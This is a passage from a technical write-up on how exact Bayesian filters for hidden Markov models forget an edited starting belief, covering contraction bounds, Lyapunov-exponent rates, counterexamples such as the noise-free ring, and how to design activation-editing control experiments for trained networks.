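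The coefficient in this argument now depends on the emissions and can approach 1 when some of them are very unlikely. The argument can fail altogether if some states cannot emit some tokens, as it does for certain chains that mix well but whose filters never forget.

*Stability of Nonlinear Filters in Nonmixing Case* (Chigansky and Liptser, 2004) gives a guarantee that holds for any emissions, even if many entries of T are zero. The chain must be able to get from any state to any other in some fixed number of steps, and at least one row of T must have no zeros. The long-run factor per token is then at most e⁻ᶜ, where c is a weighted average divided by the largest entry of T. The average is of the smallest transition probability out of each state, weighted by the long-run share of time the chain spends in that state.

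Consider a chain with these transitions:

```
0.8   0.1   0.1
0.2   0.8   0
0.2   0     0.8
```

Birkhoff's coefficient is 1, and the Dobrushin product is below 1 only if the emissions overlap by more than 0.75. The chain spends half its time in state 1, the only state whose row has no zeros. So c = 0.5 × 0.1 / 0.8 = 0.0625, and in the long run the gap is multiplied by at most 0.94 per token on average.

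This method applies more widely but gives a weaker guarantee: 0.946 for Mess3 at x = 0.05, compared with Birkhoff's 0.895. It also requires that the edited belief give every state a positive probability and that the tokens come from the real process. The proof relies on state 1 receiving its usual share of the filter's belief over time, which a hand-picked token sequence could prevent.

*Forgetting of the initial condition for the filter* (Douc, Moulines and Ritov, 2008) takes a different approach. It uses coupling, a standard technique for comparing two random processes by running them side by side. One copy of the hidden state is drawn from each starting belief, and both copies move according to their transition probabilities given the tokens. Where those probabilities overlap, the copies can be made to jump to the same state, and from then on they stay together. The total-variation gap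 between the two filters is at most the probability that the copies have not yet met.

In Mess3 the chance of meeting at each step is at least x/y, or 1/18, whatever the tokens are. Each step therefore multiplies the gap by at most 17/18, or 0.944, which is again a little weaker than Birkhoff's 17/19. Coupling has the advantage that the chance of meeting may vary with the tokens, and the copies need a good chance only when they are already close. Douc and colleagues use this for a hidden quantity that takes any real value, drifts back towards zero and receives Gaussian noise at each step. Two copies that are far apart have almost no chance of meeting, so the chance has no fixed minimum above zero. But the drift keeps bringing the copies together, and the resulting bound is exponential and the same for every sequence of observations.

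### Filters with the wrong parameters

Edits to a trained network's belief can fade exponentially even if the network has learned transition and emission probabilities that differ from the true ones. In 2000 Le Gland and Mevel proved that, under mild conditions, a filter with wrong parameters also forgets its starting belief exponentially fast. Douc and colleagues apply their own results to observations from an arbitrary process that the filter models incorrectly. For finite chains, forgetting survives a wrong model because Birkhoff's argument uses only the transition matrix inside the filter. A filter that assumes the wrong matrix therefore contracts at least as fast as the wrong matrix's coefficient guarantees.

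The table uses the two-state example again, with an edit from 0.2 to 0.9 followed by tokens 1, 1 and 2. It compares the correct filter with two that use the wrong switching probability. Each entry is the log-odds gap between an edited and an unedited run of the same filter. Both limits are for the true switching probability of 0.1.

| Tokens since the edit | Birkhoff's limit | Stronger limit | Correct filter | Assumes switching of 0.2 | Assumes switching of 0.05 |
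|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.58 | 3.58 | 3.58 | 3.58 | 3.58 |
| 1 | 2.87 | 2.60 | 2.56 | 1.80 | 3.02 |
| 2 | 2.29 | 1.97 | 1.53 | 0.74 | 2.21 |
| 3 | 1.83 | 1.53 | 0.67 | 0.22 | 1.24 |

By the third token, the correct filter's gap is well under half of either limit. An experimenter who took 0.8 per token as the predicted rate would conclude that this filter forgets too fast, even though it follows Bayes' theorem exactly. The limits are only upper bounds on the gap, so a network that forgets faster than they require has not failed.

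Neither exponential decay nor staying below both limits is evidence of correct updating. The filter that assumes too much switching stays below both limits throughout, even though it forgets much too fast. A network that recomputed its belief from the tokens at every position would also stay below them. A network that multiplied the gap by 0.57 at every token, as in the previous section, would show perfectly exponential decay.

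Breaking a limit is evidence of an error if the experimenter knows the true transition matrix and can read the beliefs accurately. The filter that assumes too little switching breaks Birkhoff's limit at the first token and the stronger limit at the first two tokens. By the third token it is within both limits, though its gap is still almost twice the correct one. In total variation, its gap after the first token is 0.42, below the limit of 0.57, so an experimenter who checked only total variation would miss the error.

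## Calculating the actual rate of forgetting

When the tokens come from the process itself, the belief gap shrinks at a definite long-run rate that depends on how often the state switches and how much the tokens reveal. In the two-state example, the hidden chain alone multiplies the gap by 0.8 per step, while the exact filter multiplies it by about 0.45 per token.

### The filter as a product of random matrices

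The filter can leave normalization until the end, as in the two-filter calculation. The unnormalized belief after n tokens is then

```
ρₙ = b T⁽ᶻ¹⁾ T⁽ᶻ²⁾ ⋯ T⁽ᶻⁿ⁾
```

Since the tokens are random, this is a product of random matrices.

If we multiply a vector by the same matrix repeatedly, its length eventually changes by a fixed factor per step, which an eigenvalue determines. Oseledec's theorem extends this to random matrices whose statistics do not change over time and whose long-run averages converge. It gives one number per dimension, λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ …, called the Lyapunov exponents, which are fixed even though the matrices are random. In the long run, the logarithm of any vector's length changes by one of these exponents per step.

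Beliefs have no negative entries, and for this reason their unnormalized versions all change at the top rate, λ₁. The entries of ρₙ add up to the probability of the tokens so far, so λ₁ is the average log-probability of the next token given the past. Chigansky writes this as λ₁ = −H, where H is the entropy rate of the tokens: the average surprise per token for a perfect predictor. (H stood for the Hilbert distance in Birkhoff's theorem. From here on it is the entropy rate, in nats.)

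Comparing two beliefs brings in the second exponent. Take the unnormalized edited and unedited beliefs as two sides of a parallelogram. The log of each side's length changes by λ₁ per token, and the log of the area changes by λ₁ + λ₂. After normalization, the gap between the beliefs is roughly the area divided by the product of the two lengths, so the log of the gap changes per token by

```
(λ₁ + λ₂) − 2λ₁ = λ₂ − λ₁
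```

The forgetting rate is therefore exp(λ₂ − λ₁), and λ₁ − λ₂ is called the Lyapunov gap. Atar and Zeitouni report that this approach essentially resolved the question for finite-state chains. In the version Atar reviews, every state can emit every token, and the chain can get from any state to any other and isn't locked into a cycle. The rate then equals exp(λ₂ − λ₁) for almost every pair of starting beliefs, and forgetting is no slower for the rest.

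Collet and Leonardi (2009), in *Loss of memory of hidden Markov models and Lyapunov exponents*, proved that for almost every token sequence, there is a pair of starting states whose difference the filter does forget this slowly, provided that all transition and emission probabilities are positive and the transition matrix is invertible. Mess3 meets these conditions whenever x is strictly between 0 and 1/3 and α is strictly between 0 and 1.

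### The two-state case

With two states we can derive the rate without Oseledec's theorem, because the area has an exact formula. Each token multiplies it by the determinant of that token's matrix. If the chain switches with probability q and tokens show the state correctly with probability a, the determinant is (1 − 2q)a(1 − a) for both tokens. Let P_u and P_v be the probabilities of the token sequence under the unedited and edited beliefs. The total-variation gap after n tokens is then exactly

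```
gap at the edit × [(1 − 2q) a (1 − a)]ⁿ / (P_u × P_v)
```

For the edit from 0.2 to 0.9 followed by tokens 1, 1 and 2, this is 0.7 × 0.128³ / (0.0648 × 0.1381) = 0.164, matching the step-by-step calculation.

On a long sequence, P_u shrinks by an average factor of e⁻ᴴ per token. P_v shrinks at the same rate, since it always stays between one eighth of P_u and 4.5 times P_u. Taking logarithms and dividing by n gives

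```
ln(forgetting rate) = 2H + ln(1 − 2q) + ln(a(1 − a))
```

Setting a = 0.5 gives a quick check. Every token is then a fair coin flip that carries no information, so H = ln 2, the first and last terms cancel, and the forgetting rate is 1 − 2q, the mixing rate. More informative tokens lower both H and the last term, but the last term falls faster, so the filter forgets faster.

Only H is hard to calculate, because HMMs in general have no closed-form expression for the entropy rate (Jurgens and Crutchfield, 2021, *Divergent Predictive States*). Simple bounds are good enough here. H is at least the entropy of the next token given the current hidden state, and at most its entropy given only the current token. With q = 0.1 and a = 0.8, the next token matches the current state with probability 0.74 and the current token with probability 0.644, so H is between 0.573 and 0.651 nats. The forgetting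 rate is therefore between 0.40 and 0.47. Conditioning on more of the past makes the bounds converge to about 0.631 nats, which gives a rate of 0.45.

At that rate a typical gap falls to 1% of its size in about six tokens. Mixing alone would take 21.

Chigansky's general two-state result extends the formula to uneven switching and any number of tokens. It replaces ln(1 − 2q) with ln|1 − q₁ − q₂|, where q₁ and q₂ are the two switching probabilities, and replaces ln(a(1 − a)) with the average of ln(E(1,z)E(2,z)) over tokens z.

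Collet and Leonardi calculate that if tokens are wrong with a small probability ε, the log of the forgetting rate is close to ln ε + ln|det T| + 2H₀, where H₀ is the entropy rate of the hidden chain. (Their printed formula has −2H₀, which is correct only if H₀ is defined as negative.) The forgetting rate is therefore roughly proportional to ε. With q = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, it is below 0.02.

### When switching is rare

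As switching between hidden states becomes rare, the mixing rate approaches 1 but the forgetting rate does not, so the filter's memory does not grow without limit. The table gives both rates for tokens with accuracy 0.8.

| Switching probability | Mixing rate | Entropy rate H (nats) | Forgetting rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| approaching 0 | approaching 1 | 0.500 | 0.44 |
| 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.596 | 0.47 |
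| 0.1 | 0.80 | 0.631 | 0.45 |
| 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.665 | 0.36 |
| 0.3 | 0.40 | 0.682 | 0.25 |

Chigansky (2006), in *Stability of the nonlinear filter for slowly switching Markov chains*, proved the general result behind the first row. Multiply every switching probability by a small number ε and let ε approach zero. In the limit,

```
ln(forgetting rate) ≤ − Σ_i μ(i) min_{j≠i} KL(E_i ‖ E_j)
```

where μ(i) is the long-run share of time in state i and E_i is the distribution of tokens that state i emits. The chain must be able to reach every state from every other in some fixed number of steps. For finite token sets, the remaining conditions reduce to one, that all states can emit the same tokens.

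With two states the limit is exact, and there is no minimum to take because each state has only one alternative. For tokens with accuracy a, the limit is −(2a − 1) ln(a/(1 − a)). At a = 0.8 this is −0.83, and its exponential is the 0.44 in the table.

To see why, suppose the state has been 1 for a long time. Both filters then give state 2 small but different probabilities. Each token multiplies both probabilities by about E(2,z)/E(1,z), and the prediction step adds nearly the same small amount to both, which cancels in their difference. Each token therefore multiplies the difference by about the same ratio. The log of this ratio averages −KL(E₁‖E₂), however rarely the state switches.

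After a real switch, the filters take some tokens to detect it, and the gap can grow in the meantime. This slows forgetting a little when switches are occasional, which is why the rate in the table is higher at 0.05 than in the limit. Chigansky proved that this hump exists for the symmetric two-state chain, so slowing the chain down can make its filter forget faster.

The limit can also differ from the behaviour of a chain that never switches. Suppose two of three states emit tokens with identical probabilities and the third does not. If the chain is frozen in one of the two, no token can correct an edit that moves probability between them. But if the chain switches at all, it keeps returning to the third state, where both filters come to assign nearly all their probability to that state. As ε shrinks, these visits become rarer but longer, so the share of time spent there stays constant.

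*Stability of the nonlinear filter for slowly switching HMM* (Chigansky) uses a comparison with the Kalman–Bucy filter to show that this depends on having finitely many states. When the hidden quantity is a real number that drifts more and more slowly, the filter's forgetting rate does approach 1, because evidence narrows down a real number only gradually, whereas it can single out one of a few states exponentially fast.

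### Computing the rate for any finite model

With three or more states the second exponent usually has no formula, so the practical method is simulation. Multiplying the matrices directly fails because the product's size changes exponentially, which destroys precision, and because its norm gives only the top exponent (*Eigenvector Geometry as a New Route to Criticality in Random Multiplicative Systems*, 2025). The standard remedy is to follow several vectors at once and make them perpendicular again after each step (*The Lyapunov Characteristic Exponents and their computation*, 2008). A QR decomposition does this by splitting the matrix W of these vectors into a matrix Q with perpendicular unit columns and an upper triangular matrix R. The diagonal of R gives how much each direction stretched or shrank.

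```
draw a hidden state from the chain's long-run distribution
simulate N tokens from it
Q = first two columns of the identity matrix
s1 = s2 = 0
for each token z:
    W = transpose(T⁽ᶻ⁾) × Q
    Q, R = QR decomposition of W
    s1 = s1 + ln|R(1,1)|
    s2 = s2 + ln|R(2,2)|
forgetting rate ≈ exp((s2 − s1) / N)
```

Two checks catch most mistakes. First, −s1/N should match the exact filter's average prediction loss on the same tokens. Second, if the code tracks as many columns as there are states, the exponents should sum to the average of ln|det T⁽ᶻ⁾|. If R(2,2) is ever zero, as it is when a token identifies the state with certainty, the filter forgets completely at that token and the second exponent is minus infinity.

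Running two exact filters side by side and measuring the gap between them also gives the rate, but only over a short run of tokens. At a rate of 0.45, the gap shrinks to the rounding error of double-precision arithmetic after about 46 tokens.

### How much short sequences vary

The long-run rate can poorly predict forgetting in any one short sequence. Three tokens after an edit from 0.2 to 0.9, the total-variation gap is between 0.03 and 0.26, depending on which of the eight possible continuations occurs. Even with an error-free filter, the gap is therefore multiplied by an average factor of between 0.36 and 0.72 per token.

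For longer sequences in the same process, the average log factor over n tokens has a standard deviation of about 0.78/√n. Over ten tokens, one standard deviation either side of the long-run value covers factors from 0.35 to 0.58. Over 1,000 tokens the range is 0.44 to 0.46, and the standard error falls to 1% at about 6,000 tokens. The constants differ between processes, and an experimenter can estimate them by cutting the simulation into blocks as long as the experiment's sequences and calculating the rate in each block.

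The variation also means that averaging gaps gives a different answer from averaging their logarithms. In the two-state example, the mean total-variation gap over all sequences is multiplied by about 0.55 per token in the long run, not 0.45. In a minority of sequences, mixed evidence keeps the belief near even odds, so their gaps stay much larger and dominate the mean.

The difference is even larger for KL. When the gap is small, KL is proportional to its square, so on a typical sequence KL is multiplied by about 0.45², or 0.20, per token. The expected KL in the earlier table was multiplied by about 0.36 per token, so it shrank more slowly. Both numbers are correct, and which one to compare with a network's results depends on how the experimenter averaged them.

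Mathematicians describe the growth of such averages with generalised Lyapunov exponents. These are harder to estimate by simulation, because a plain random sample may miss the rare sequences that contribute most to the average. *Estimating generalised Lyapunov exponents for products of random matrices* (Vanneste, 2009) proposes a Monte Carlo method that uses resampling to concentrate on those sequences. For short continuations, an experimenter can avoid sampling by enumerating every sequence.

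### The rate for Mess3

For Mess3, the procedure needs only the three token matrices at the chosen x and α. The determinants also give limits on the answer, which make a useful check on the code. With β = (1 − α)/2, x below 1/3 and α at least 1/3,

```
½ [3H + ln((1 − 3x)² α β²)]  ≤  ln(forgetting rate)  ≤  2H + ln((1 − 3x) α β)
```

The lower limit holds because the three exponents sum to the log determinant, ln((1 − 3x)² α β²), and the third exponent cannot exceed the second. The upper limit holds because a prediction step multiplies any area by at most 1 − 3x and a reweighting step multiplies it by at most αβ. When the tokens are useless, at α = 1/3, both limits equal ln(1 − 3x), so the forgetting rate is again the mixing rate. *Bounds on Lyapunov exponents via entropy accumulation* (2019) notes that bounds of this kind become tighter when applied to products of several matrices at a time,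 but take more work to evaluate.

Setting x = 0.05 and α = 0.85 reproduces the matrices of Shai and colleagues. With these values, conditioning on two or three earlier tokens puts H between 0.787 and 0.798 nats. The forgetting rate is then between 0.19 and 0.27 per token, far below the mixing rate of 0.85.

At these rates, a typical gap falls to 1% of its original size in three or four tokens, whereas Birkhoff's single-step coefficient guarantees a gap below 0.01 only after 42 tokens. A ten-token context is therefore long enough to observe nearly all of the forgetting, but most of the measurable signal is in the first few tokens after the edit. Over so few tokens, the exact two-filter path is a better target than the long-run rate.

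## When a correct filter forgets slowly or never

In Mess3, informative tokens make the filter forget several times faster than the hidden chain mixes. In other processes, tokens make the filter forget more slowly than the chain mixes, and a correct filter can keep an edit forever even though the chain mixes quickly.

### A ring of four states

Chigansky and Liptser analyze an example from a 1975 paper by Kaijser, in which a Markov chain has four states, numbered 1 to 4 and arranged in a ring. At each step the chain either stays where it is or moves forward one state (from 4 back to 1), each with probability 1/2. The observer sees, without error, only whether the new state is odd or even.

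The chain mixes quickly. Its transition matrix has eigenvalues 1, 0 and ½ ± ½i, and the last two have magnitude 0.707, which is the mixing rate. Without observed tokens, the gap between two beliefs halves every two steps.

Suppose the last token was odd. The unedited belief gives state 1 a probability of 0.9 and state 3 a probability of 0.1, and the edit swaps them. The prediction step splits each probability equally between staying and moving. The next token shows which happened, since it is odd if the state stayed and even if it moved. Either way, reweighting removes half of each probability, and normalizing scales the remaining halves back to 0.9 and 0.1.

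| Token | Unedited belief in states 1 to 4 | Edited belief in states 1 to 4 | Total-variation gap | Gap if nobody saw the tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the edit | 0.9, 0, 0.1, 0 | 0.1, 0, 0.9, 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Odd | 0.9, 0, 0.1, 0 | 0.1, 0, 0.9, 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Even | 0, 0.9, 0, 0.1 | 0, 0.1, 0, 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Even | 0, 0.9, 0, 0.1 | 0, 0.1, 0, 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Odd | 0.1, 0, 0.9, 0 | 0.9, 0, 0.1, 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

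The gap never closes, because no token is evidence for one of two opposite states over the other. From either state, the next token is equally likely to be odd or even. The Lyapunov gap is therefore zero, and the forgetting rate is 1.

Mixing doesn't make the filter forget, because the tokens reveal exactly how often the chain has moved. The chain mixes only in the sense that someone who doesn't see the tokens loses that count. An observer who knew the starting state would know every later state, and one who is 90% sure of the starting state stays exactly 90% sure. The guarantees based on Birkhoff's theorem don't apply, because odd states never emit the even token.

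### The same ring with noisy tokens

If each token is wrong with probability ε, the observer can no longer be certain when the state moved and gradually loses count, so the filter starts to forget.

The ring is simple enough to calculate how fast. At any noise level the tokens are fair coin flips whatever the belief, so both filters divide by the same total and the gap between them updates linearly. Any disagreement about odd versus even disappears at the first prediction step. For the rest, let d₁ be the edited value of b(1) − b(3) minus the unedited value, and let d₂ be the same for b(2) − b(4). An odd token then gives

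```
d₁′ = (1 − ε)(d₁ − d₂)        d₂′ = ε(d₁ + d₂)
```

and an even token gives the same with ε and 1 − ε swapped. Averaging over the two tokens multiplies d₁² + d₂² by (1 − ε)² + ε². The root-mean-square gap therefore shrinks by a factor of exactly √(1 − 2ε + 2ε²) per token, which runs from 1 for perfect tokens to 0.707 for useless ones. Between these extremes, the long-run rate on a typical sequence is slightly lower:

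| Chance that a token is wrong | Mixing rate | Forgetting rate | Tokens until a typical gap falls to 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.707 | 1 | never |
| 0.01 | 0.707 | 0.990 | 456 |
| 0.05 | 0.707 | 0.949 | 87 |
| 0.1 | 0.707 | 0.894 | 41 |
| 0.5 | 0.707 | 0.707 | 13 |

Clearer tokens make the filter forget more slowly in the ring, although they made it forget faster in the two-state example. In the ring, they help the observer count moves but give no information about where the count started. So an experimenter cannot work out the forgetting rate from the mixing rate, or even tell which is larger. The filter forgets more slowly than the process mixes in the noisy ring, but faster in Mess3.

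### The gap in Kunita's proof

Examples like the ring exposed the error in Kunita's 1971 proof. Kunita argued that if the hidden process forgets its remote past, the filter's beliefs settle into the same long-run pattern whatever belief it starts from. In the noise-free ring, the long-run pattern depends on the starting belief. If the filter starts with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 on opposite states, its two probabilities stay 0.9 and 0.1 forever, and if it starts with 0.6 and 0.4, they stay 0.6 and 0.4.

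Kunita's faulty step was to assume that the state in the remote past adds no information about the present state once the full record of tokens is known. For a mixing chain, the remote state reveals nothing about the present by itself. In the ring, however, the tokens alone leave two opposite states possible, and adding the remote state determines the present state exactly. Baxendale, Chigansky and Liptser pointed out the error in *Asymptotic Stability of the Wonham Filter*, using a continuous-time version of the ring.

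*On the exchange of intersection and supremum of sigma-fields in filtering theory* (van Handel, 2010) gives an even starker example. The hidden state is the last two flips of a fair coin, and the token shows only whether they differ. After two steps the hidden state contains only new flips, so the chain has completely forgotten its start and its mixing rate is 0. But an observer who is 90% sure of the latest flip can use each token to work out the next flip with the same 90% confidence, so the initial belief never fades and the forgetting rate is 1.

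Kunita's theorem was about noisy observations, so these examples do not refute it. Baxendale and colleagues prove that its conclusion holds for noisy observations of a chain with finitely many states. If the chain can get from every state to every other, the filter forgets exponentially fast at any noise level above zero.

van Handel (2009), in *The Stability of Conditional Markov Processes and Markov Chains in Random Environments*, closed much of the gap for general processes. If the chain's distribution converges to its long-run distribution in total variation, and every state can produce every observation, then filters started from any two beliefs converge. The proof looks at the hidden state given the whole record of tokens. It is still a Markov chain, but its transition probabilities now depend on the tokens. When every state can emit every token, the tokens change the sizes of these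 probabilities without ruling out any transition, so the chain still mixes. In the noise-free ring, the tokens rule out either staying or moving at every step. What remains is a deterministic chain, in which two copies that start at opposite states never meet.

Van Handel had conjectured that a weaker form of mixing would be enough, but the 2010 paper disproves this. Its counterexample has infinitely many states and such a long memory that an observer can average out the noise and recover the noise-free case. With finitely many states, the two forms of mixing are the same, so an experimenter only needs to check that the chain mixes and that every state can emit every token. Mess3 meets both conditions unless a parameter takes an extreme value.

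### Hidden quantities that never change

Suppose a coin lands heads with probability either 0.8 or 0.2, and each token is one toss. The hidden state is the coin's bias, which never changes, so the mixing rate is 1. The prediction step therefore leaves the belief unchanged, so only evidence can remove an edit.

Each head adds ln 4, or 1.39, to the log-odds that the bias is 0.8, and each tail subtracts the same amount. The edited and unedited filters make the same updates, so an edit from 0.9 to 0.1 leaves a permanent log-odds gap of 4.39, as if the edited filter had seen 3.2 extra tails. The total-variation gap still closes, because both beliefs approach certainty. If the bias really is 0.8, the log-odds rise by 0.83 per toss on average, and the total-variation gap is multiplied by 0.44 per toss in the long run, as in the two-state process when switching is very rare. Whether the filter appears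 to forget the edit therefore depends on which gap an experimenter measures.

Edits last much longer when the bias can take any value between 0 and 1. With a uniform prior, the expected bias after 8 heads and 2 tails is 9/12. An edit that swaps the two counts changes it to 3/12. After n more tosses, the edited and unedited values differ by 6/(12 + n). This gap is 0.5 at the edit, 0.25 after 12 tosses, and 0.01 after 588. It shrinks more slowly than any exponential, so the forgetting rate is 1. *Discrete time nonlinear filters with informative observations are stable* includes the Gaussian equivalent, in which the filter estimates a fixed number from noisy readings. If the prior and the noise both have variance 1, a gap between the estimates falls to 1/(1 + n) of its initial size after n readings.

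A network that has to learn an HMM's parameters from its context must infer both kinds of hidden quantity at once. Suppose the two-state process, with tokens of accuracy 0.8, switches with probability 0.1 or 0.3, and the network isn't told which. If the true probability is 0.1, an edit to the belief about the current state shrinks to 1% of its size in about six tokens once the network has learned this. But an edit to the belief about the switching probability lasts well over a hundred tokens, because each token provides only 0.02 to 0.03 nats of evidence about it on average.

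We can treat the switching probability and the current state as a single hidden chain with two groups of states and no transitions between the groups. For such chains observed through white noise, Baxendale and colleagues prove that the filter is stable if it is stable within each group and the observations eventually identify the group. The observations will do so if the groups differ in the average of the observed signal or in its correlation over time. In this example the averages are equal, but consecutive tokens match with probability 0.644 in one group and 0.572 in the other.

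### Edits that give the truth zero probability

Bayes' theorem multiplies probabilities, so a probability of zero stays zero. If the hidden quantity never changes, no later observation can undo an edit that gives its true value zero probability. A filter that assigns probability 1 to a coin's bias being 0.2 when it is 0.8 incurs an extra log loss of 0.83 nats per toss on average, forever.

If an edit instead reduces the probability of the true bias to one in a million, the log-odds start at −13.8. They return to even after about 17 tosses on average, and the total expected loss is at most 13.8 nats.

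If the state can change, the prediction step may make the zero probability positive again, as it does in Mess3. *Discrete time nonlinear filters with informative observations are stable* notes that zeros in a starting belief can be harmless if the transitions make them positive after some number of steps and every state can produce every observation. Zeros are permanent in the noise-free ring, where an edit to certainty in state 3, when the state is really 1, moves round the ring unchanged and no token ever contradicts it. Leaving a small probability, such as 0.01, on every value is safer unless the experiment is meant to test permanence.

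### Observability and detectability

The coin example shows that a filter can forget through evidence alone. *Observability and Nonlinear Filtering* (van Handel, 2007) gives a general condition for this, called observability. A process is observable if no two different starting beliefs give the same probabilities to all token sequences.

We can use linear algebra to check whether a finite HMM is observable. For each token sequence, the vector T⁽ᶻ¹⁾⋯T⁽ᶻᵏ⁾**1** lists the probability of that sequence from each starting state. The process is observable if these vectors span as many dimensions as there are states. In Mess3, the three single-token vectors are enough unless x or α equals 1/3. In the ring, each vector has the same entry for every state, so the vectors span one dimension out of four.

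For Mess3, the limit on total prediction loss explains why observability leads to forgetting. If that limit is finite, the expected loss per token must go to zero, so the two filters' predictions converge. Since the next-token probabilities determine the belief, the beliefs must converge too. The argument does not require the hidden state to change. McDonald and Yüksel extend it to processes where the expected value of some function of the next few observations can approximate any continuous function of the state. In their setting, the proof first shows that the predicted beliefs converge, and a further argument is needed for the beliefs that include the latest token.

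Detectability is a weaker condition, under which the tokens need not reveal every difference between starting beliefs as long as the chain itself forgets the rest. *Variance Decay Property for Filter Stability* (2023) defines it for finite-state processes by requiring that the observations reveal every function of the state whose value never changes.

Van Handel proved that for finitely many states observed through white noise, the filter is stable if and only if the process is detectable. To see why detectability is necessary, suppose the hidden state is which of two coins with the same bias is being tossed. No toss can correct an edit that moves probability from one coin to the other. For the same kind of process, *Backward Map for Filter Stability Analysis* (Kim, Joshi and Mehta, 2024) defines a constant that measures how quickly disagreement between filters dissipates, and shows that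 it is positive exactly when the process is detectable.

The theorem fails without noise. The noise-free ring is detectable, because the chain multiplies the difference between opposite states by 0.707 at each step, but its filter is unstable. *Duality Theory for Filter Stability in Hidden Markov Models* gives sufficient conditions for stability when there are finitely many states and tokens. Observability is enough if the edited and unedited beliefs rule out the same states. Mixing or detectability is enough if every state can emit every token.

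### An unstable state with a stable filter

Informative observations can even overcome a hidden process that amplifies differences. Suppose a hidden number x doubles at each step and receives random noise w, and the observer sees the result with measurement noise v. Both noises are Gaussian with variance 1:

```
x′ = 2x + w        y = x′ + v
```

The exact filter here is the Kalman filter. Its belief is a normal distribution with mean m and variance P, and each update has two steps:

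```
predict:    mean 2m,  variance M = 4P + 1
update:     K = M / (M + 1),   m′ = 2m + K(y − 2m),   P′ = K
```

K is the weight the filter gives to the new observation. The variance settles where P = (4P + 1)/(4P + 2), which gives P = K = 0.809. If the edit changes only the mean, both filters keep the same variance, and y cancels when we subtract one mean from the other, so each update multiplies the gap between the means by 2(1 − K), or 0.382. An edit that shifts the mean by 10 leaves gaps of 3.82, 1.46, 0.56 and 0.21 after the next four observations. Without observations, the gaps would be 20, 40, 80 and 160.

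The stability result in *Discrete time nonlinear filters with informative observations are stable* covers this example and many nonlinear ones. It requires each observation to be an invertible function of the state, plus noise, with mild conditions on the function and the noise. It assumes nothing about how the hidden state moves, but it gives no rate of forgetting. In *Forgetting of the Initial Distribution for Nonergodic Hidden Markov Chains*, Douc, Gassiat and colleagues (2010) obtain exponential rates for some hidden processes that never settle into a steady state. Their conditions require each observation to narrow down the range of likely states, and the transitions to mix within that range.

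The noise w also matters. Suppose we remove it and the edit sets the variance to zero as well as moving the mean. Then M and K are both zero, observations have no effect on the estimate, and the gap doubles at each step. This is the Gaussian version of assigning zero probability to the true state. With w present, the first prediction step restores the variance to 1 and the filter recovers. The classical stability theory of the Kalman filter therefore assumes controllability as well as observability. Controllability here means that noise reaches every part of the hidden state.

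### Using these cases as controls

Correct filters and faulty networks can both lose an edit, so cases in which a correct filter keeps the edit are a stricter test. A network that loses the edit in these cases is not updating the edited belief correctly.

The easiest control is the coin whose bias is either 0.8 or 0.2. If both are equally likely at first, one head gives a belief of 0.8 that the bias is 0.8. An experimenter can change this belief to 0.2 and then supply two heads and two tails in any order. After these four tosses, the correct belief is still 0.8 without the edit and 0.2 with it, so the log-odds gap remains 2.77. A network that had learned to multiply the gap by 0.57 at every token, which roughly matched the correct filter in an earlier example, would have a gap of only 0.29. Balanced sequences also keep both beliefs away from certainty, where large differences in log-odds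 are hard to read from activations. About 15% of four-toss sequences are balanced under either bias, so a network will have seen many of them in training.

The ring needs a small change before it can serve as a control. Its tokens are fair coin flips whatever the belief, so a network trained to predict them gains nothing by representing the state. Representing the state becomes useful if, at each step, the process replaces the odd or even token with one that identifies the state, with probability 0.1. This probability is the same in every state, so the filter behaves as before between identifying tokens.

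After a naming token, a correct filter is certain of the state and can track it by counting moves. The experimenter can then change certainty in state 1 to a belief of 0.1 in state 1 and 0.9 in state 3. A correct filter carries these two probabilities round the ring until the next naming token, which makes the edited and unedited beliefs identical again. The edit should add ln 10, or 2.30 nats, to the prediction loss at that token, however long the wait. If a network's added loss declines as the wait gets longer, the network is losing an edit that it should keep.

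Making 10% of the odd and even tokens wrong gives a matched comparison. The chain still mixes at 0.707 per step, but the correct forgetting rate between naming tokens drops from 1 to 0.894. A network whose edits faded at 0.707 in both versions would be following the mixing of the hidden chain and ignoring the information in the tokens.

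## Making an edit that the network uses as a belief

Measuring how fast an edited belief fades makes sense only if the edit put that belief into the network. If an experimenter overwrites some activations and finds no effect three tokens later, the network may have forgotten the belief, or the edit may have changed numbers that the network never uses. The prediction at the edited position can distinguish these cases, because if the edit changed the belief, the next-token prediction there should immediately match the new belief.

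An edit that works only partly is harder to spot. In the two-state example, an edit from 0.2 to 0.9 should raise the predicted probability of token 1 from 0.356 to 0.692. If the edit is too weak and in effect leaves the network with a belief of 0.6, the predicted probability is 0.548. The log-odds gap between the edited and original beliefs is then 1.79, half the intended 3.58. If the next token is a 1, perfect updating reduces this gap to 1.37, but the experimenter expects 2.56. An experimenter who hadn't checked the prediction at the edit would conclude that the network forgets much too fast.

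In the two-state process and in Mess3, the next-token prediction determines the belief, so the experimenter can compute the belief that the edit actually installed from the network's prediction and run the exact filter from there. In the exclusive-or process RRXOR, many beliefs give the same next-token prediction, so a correct prediction is necessary but not sufficient to show that the edit installed the right belief.

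### Four ways to write a belief

The simplest method inverts a linear probe. If the probe reads the belief as Wa + c from the activation a, the smallest change that makes it read b′ instead of b is

```
Δa = W⁺ (b′ − b)
```

where W⁺ is the pseudoinverse of W. This works for any target belief and needs nothing beyond the probe. However, least squares chooses W only to read the belief accurately, and a probe can do that with directions that the network itself ignores.

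Splicing takes the new belief from another sequence, called the donor. Copying the donor's whole activation guarantees a state that the network produces, but it also copies unrelated information about the donor, such as its latest token. Copying only the part in a chosen subspace limits this. The experimenter can instead fit an encoder, which predicts activations from beliefs (a ≈ Eb + d), and add E(b′ − b) to the activation to change the belief from b to b′. This method can also use target beliefs that no donor has.

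A cruder method replaces the activation with a state average, which is the mean activation over sequences in which the hidden state was A. This needs no probe, but the average represents less than certainty about A. After one token of Mess3 with x = 0.05 and α = 0.85, the correct belief in the true state averages 0.85 × 0.85 + 2 × 0.075 × 0.075 = 0.73. If the network encodes beliefs linearly, the average activation also represents a belief of 0.73 in A. An experimenter who compares the edit's effect with the prediction for certainty will find the edit too weak.

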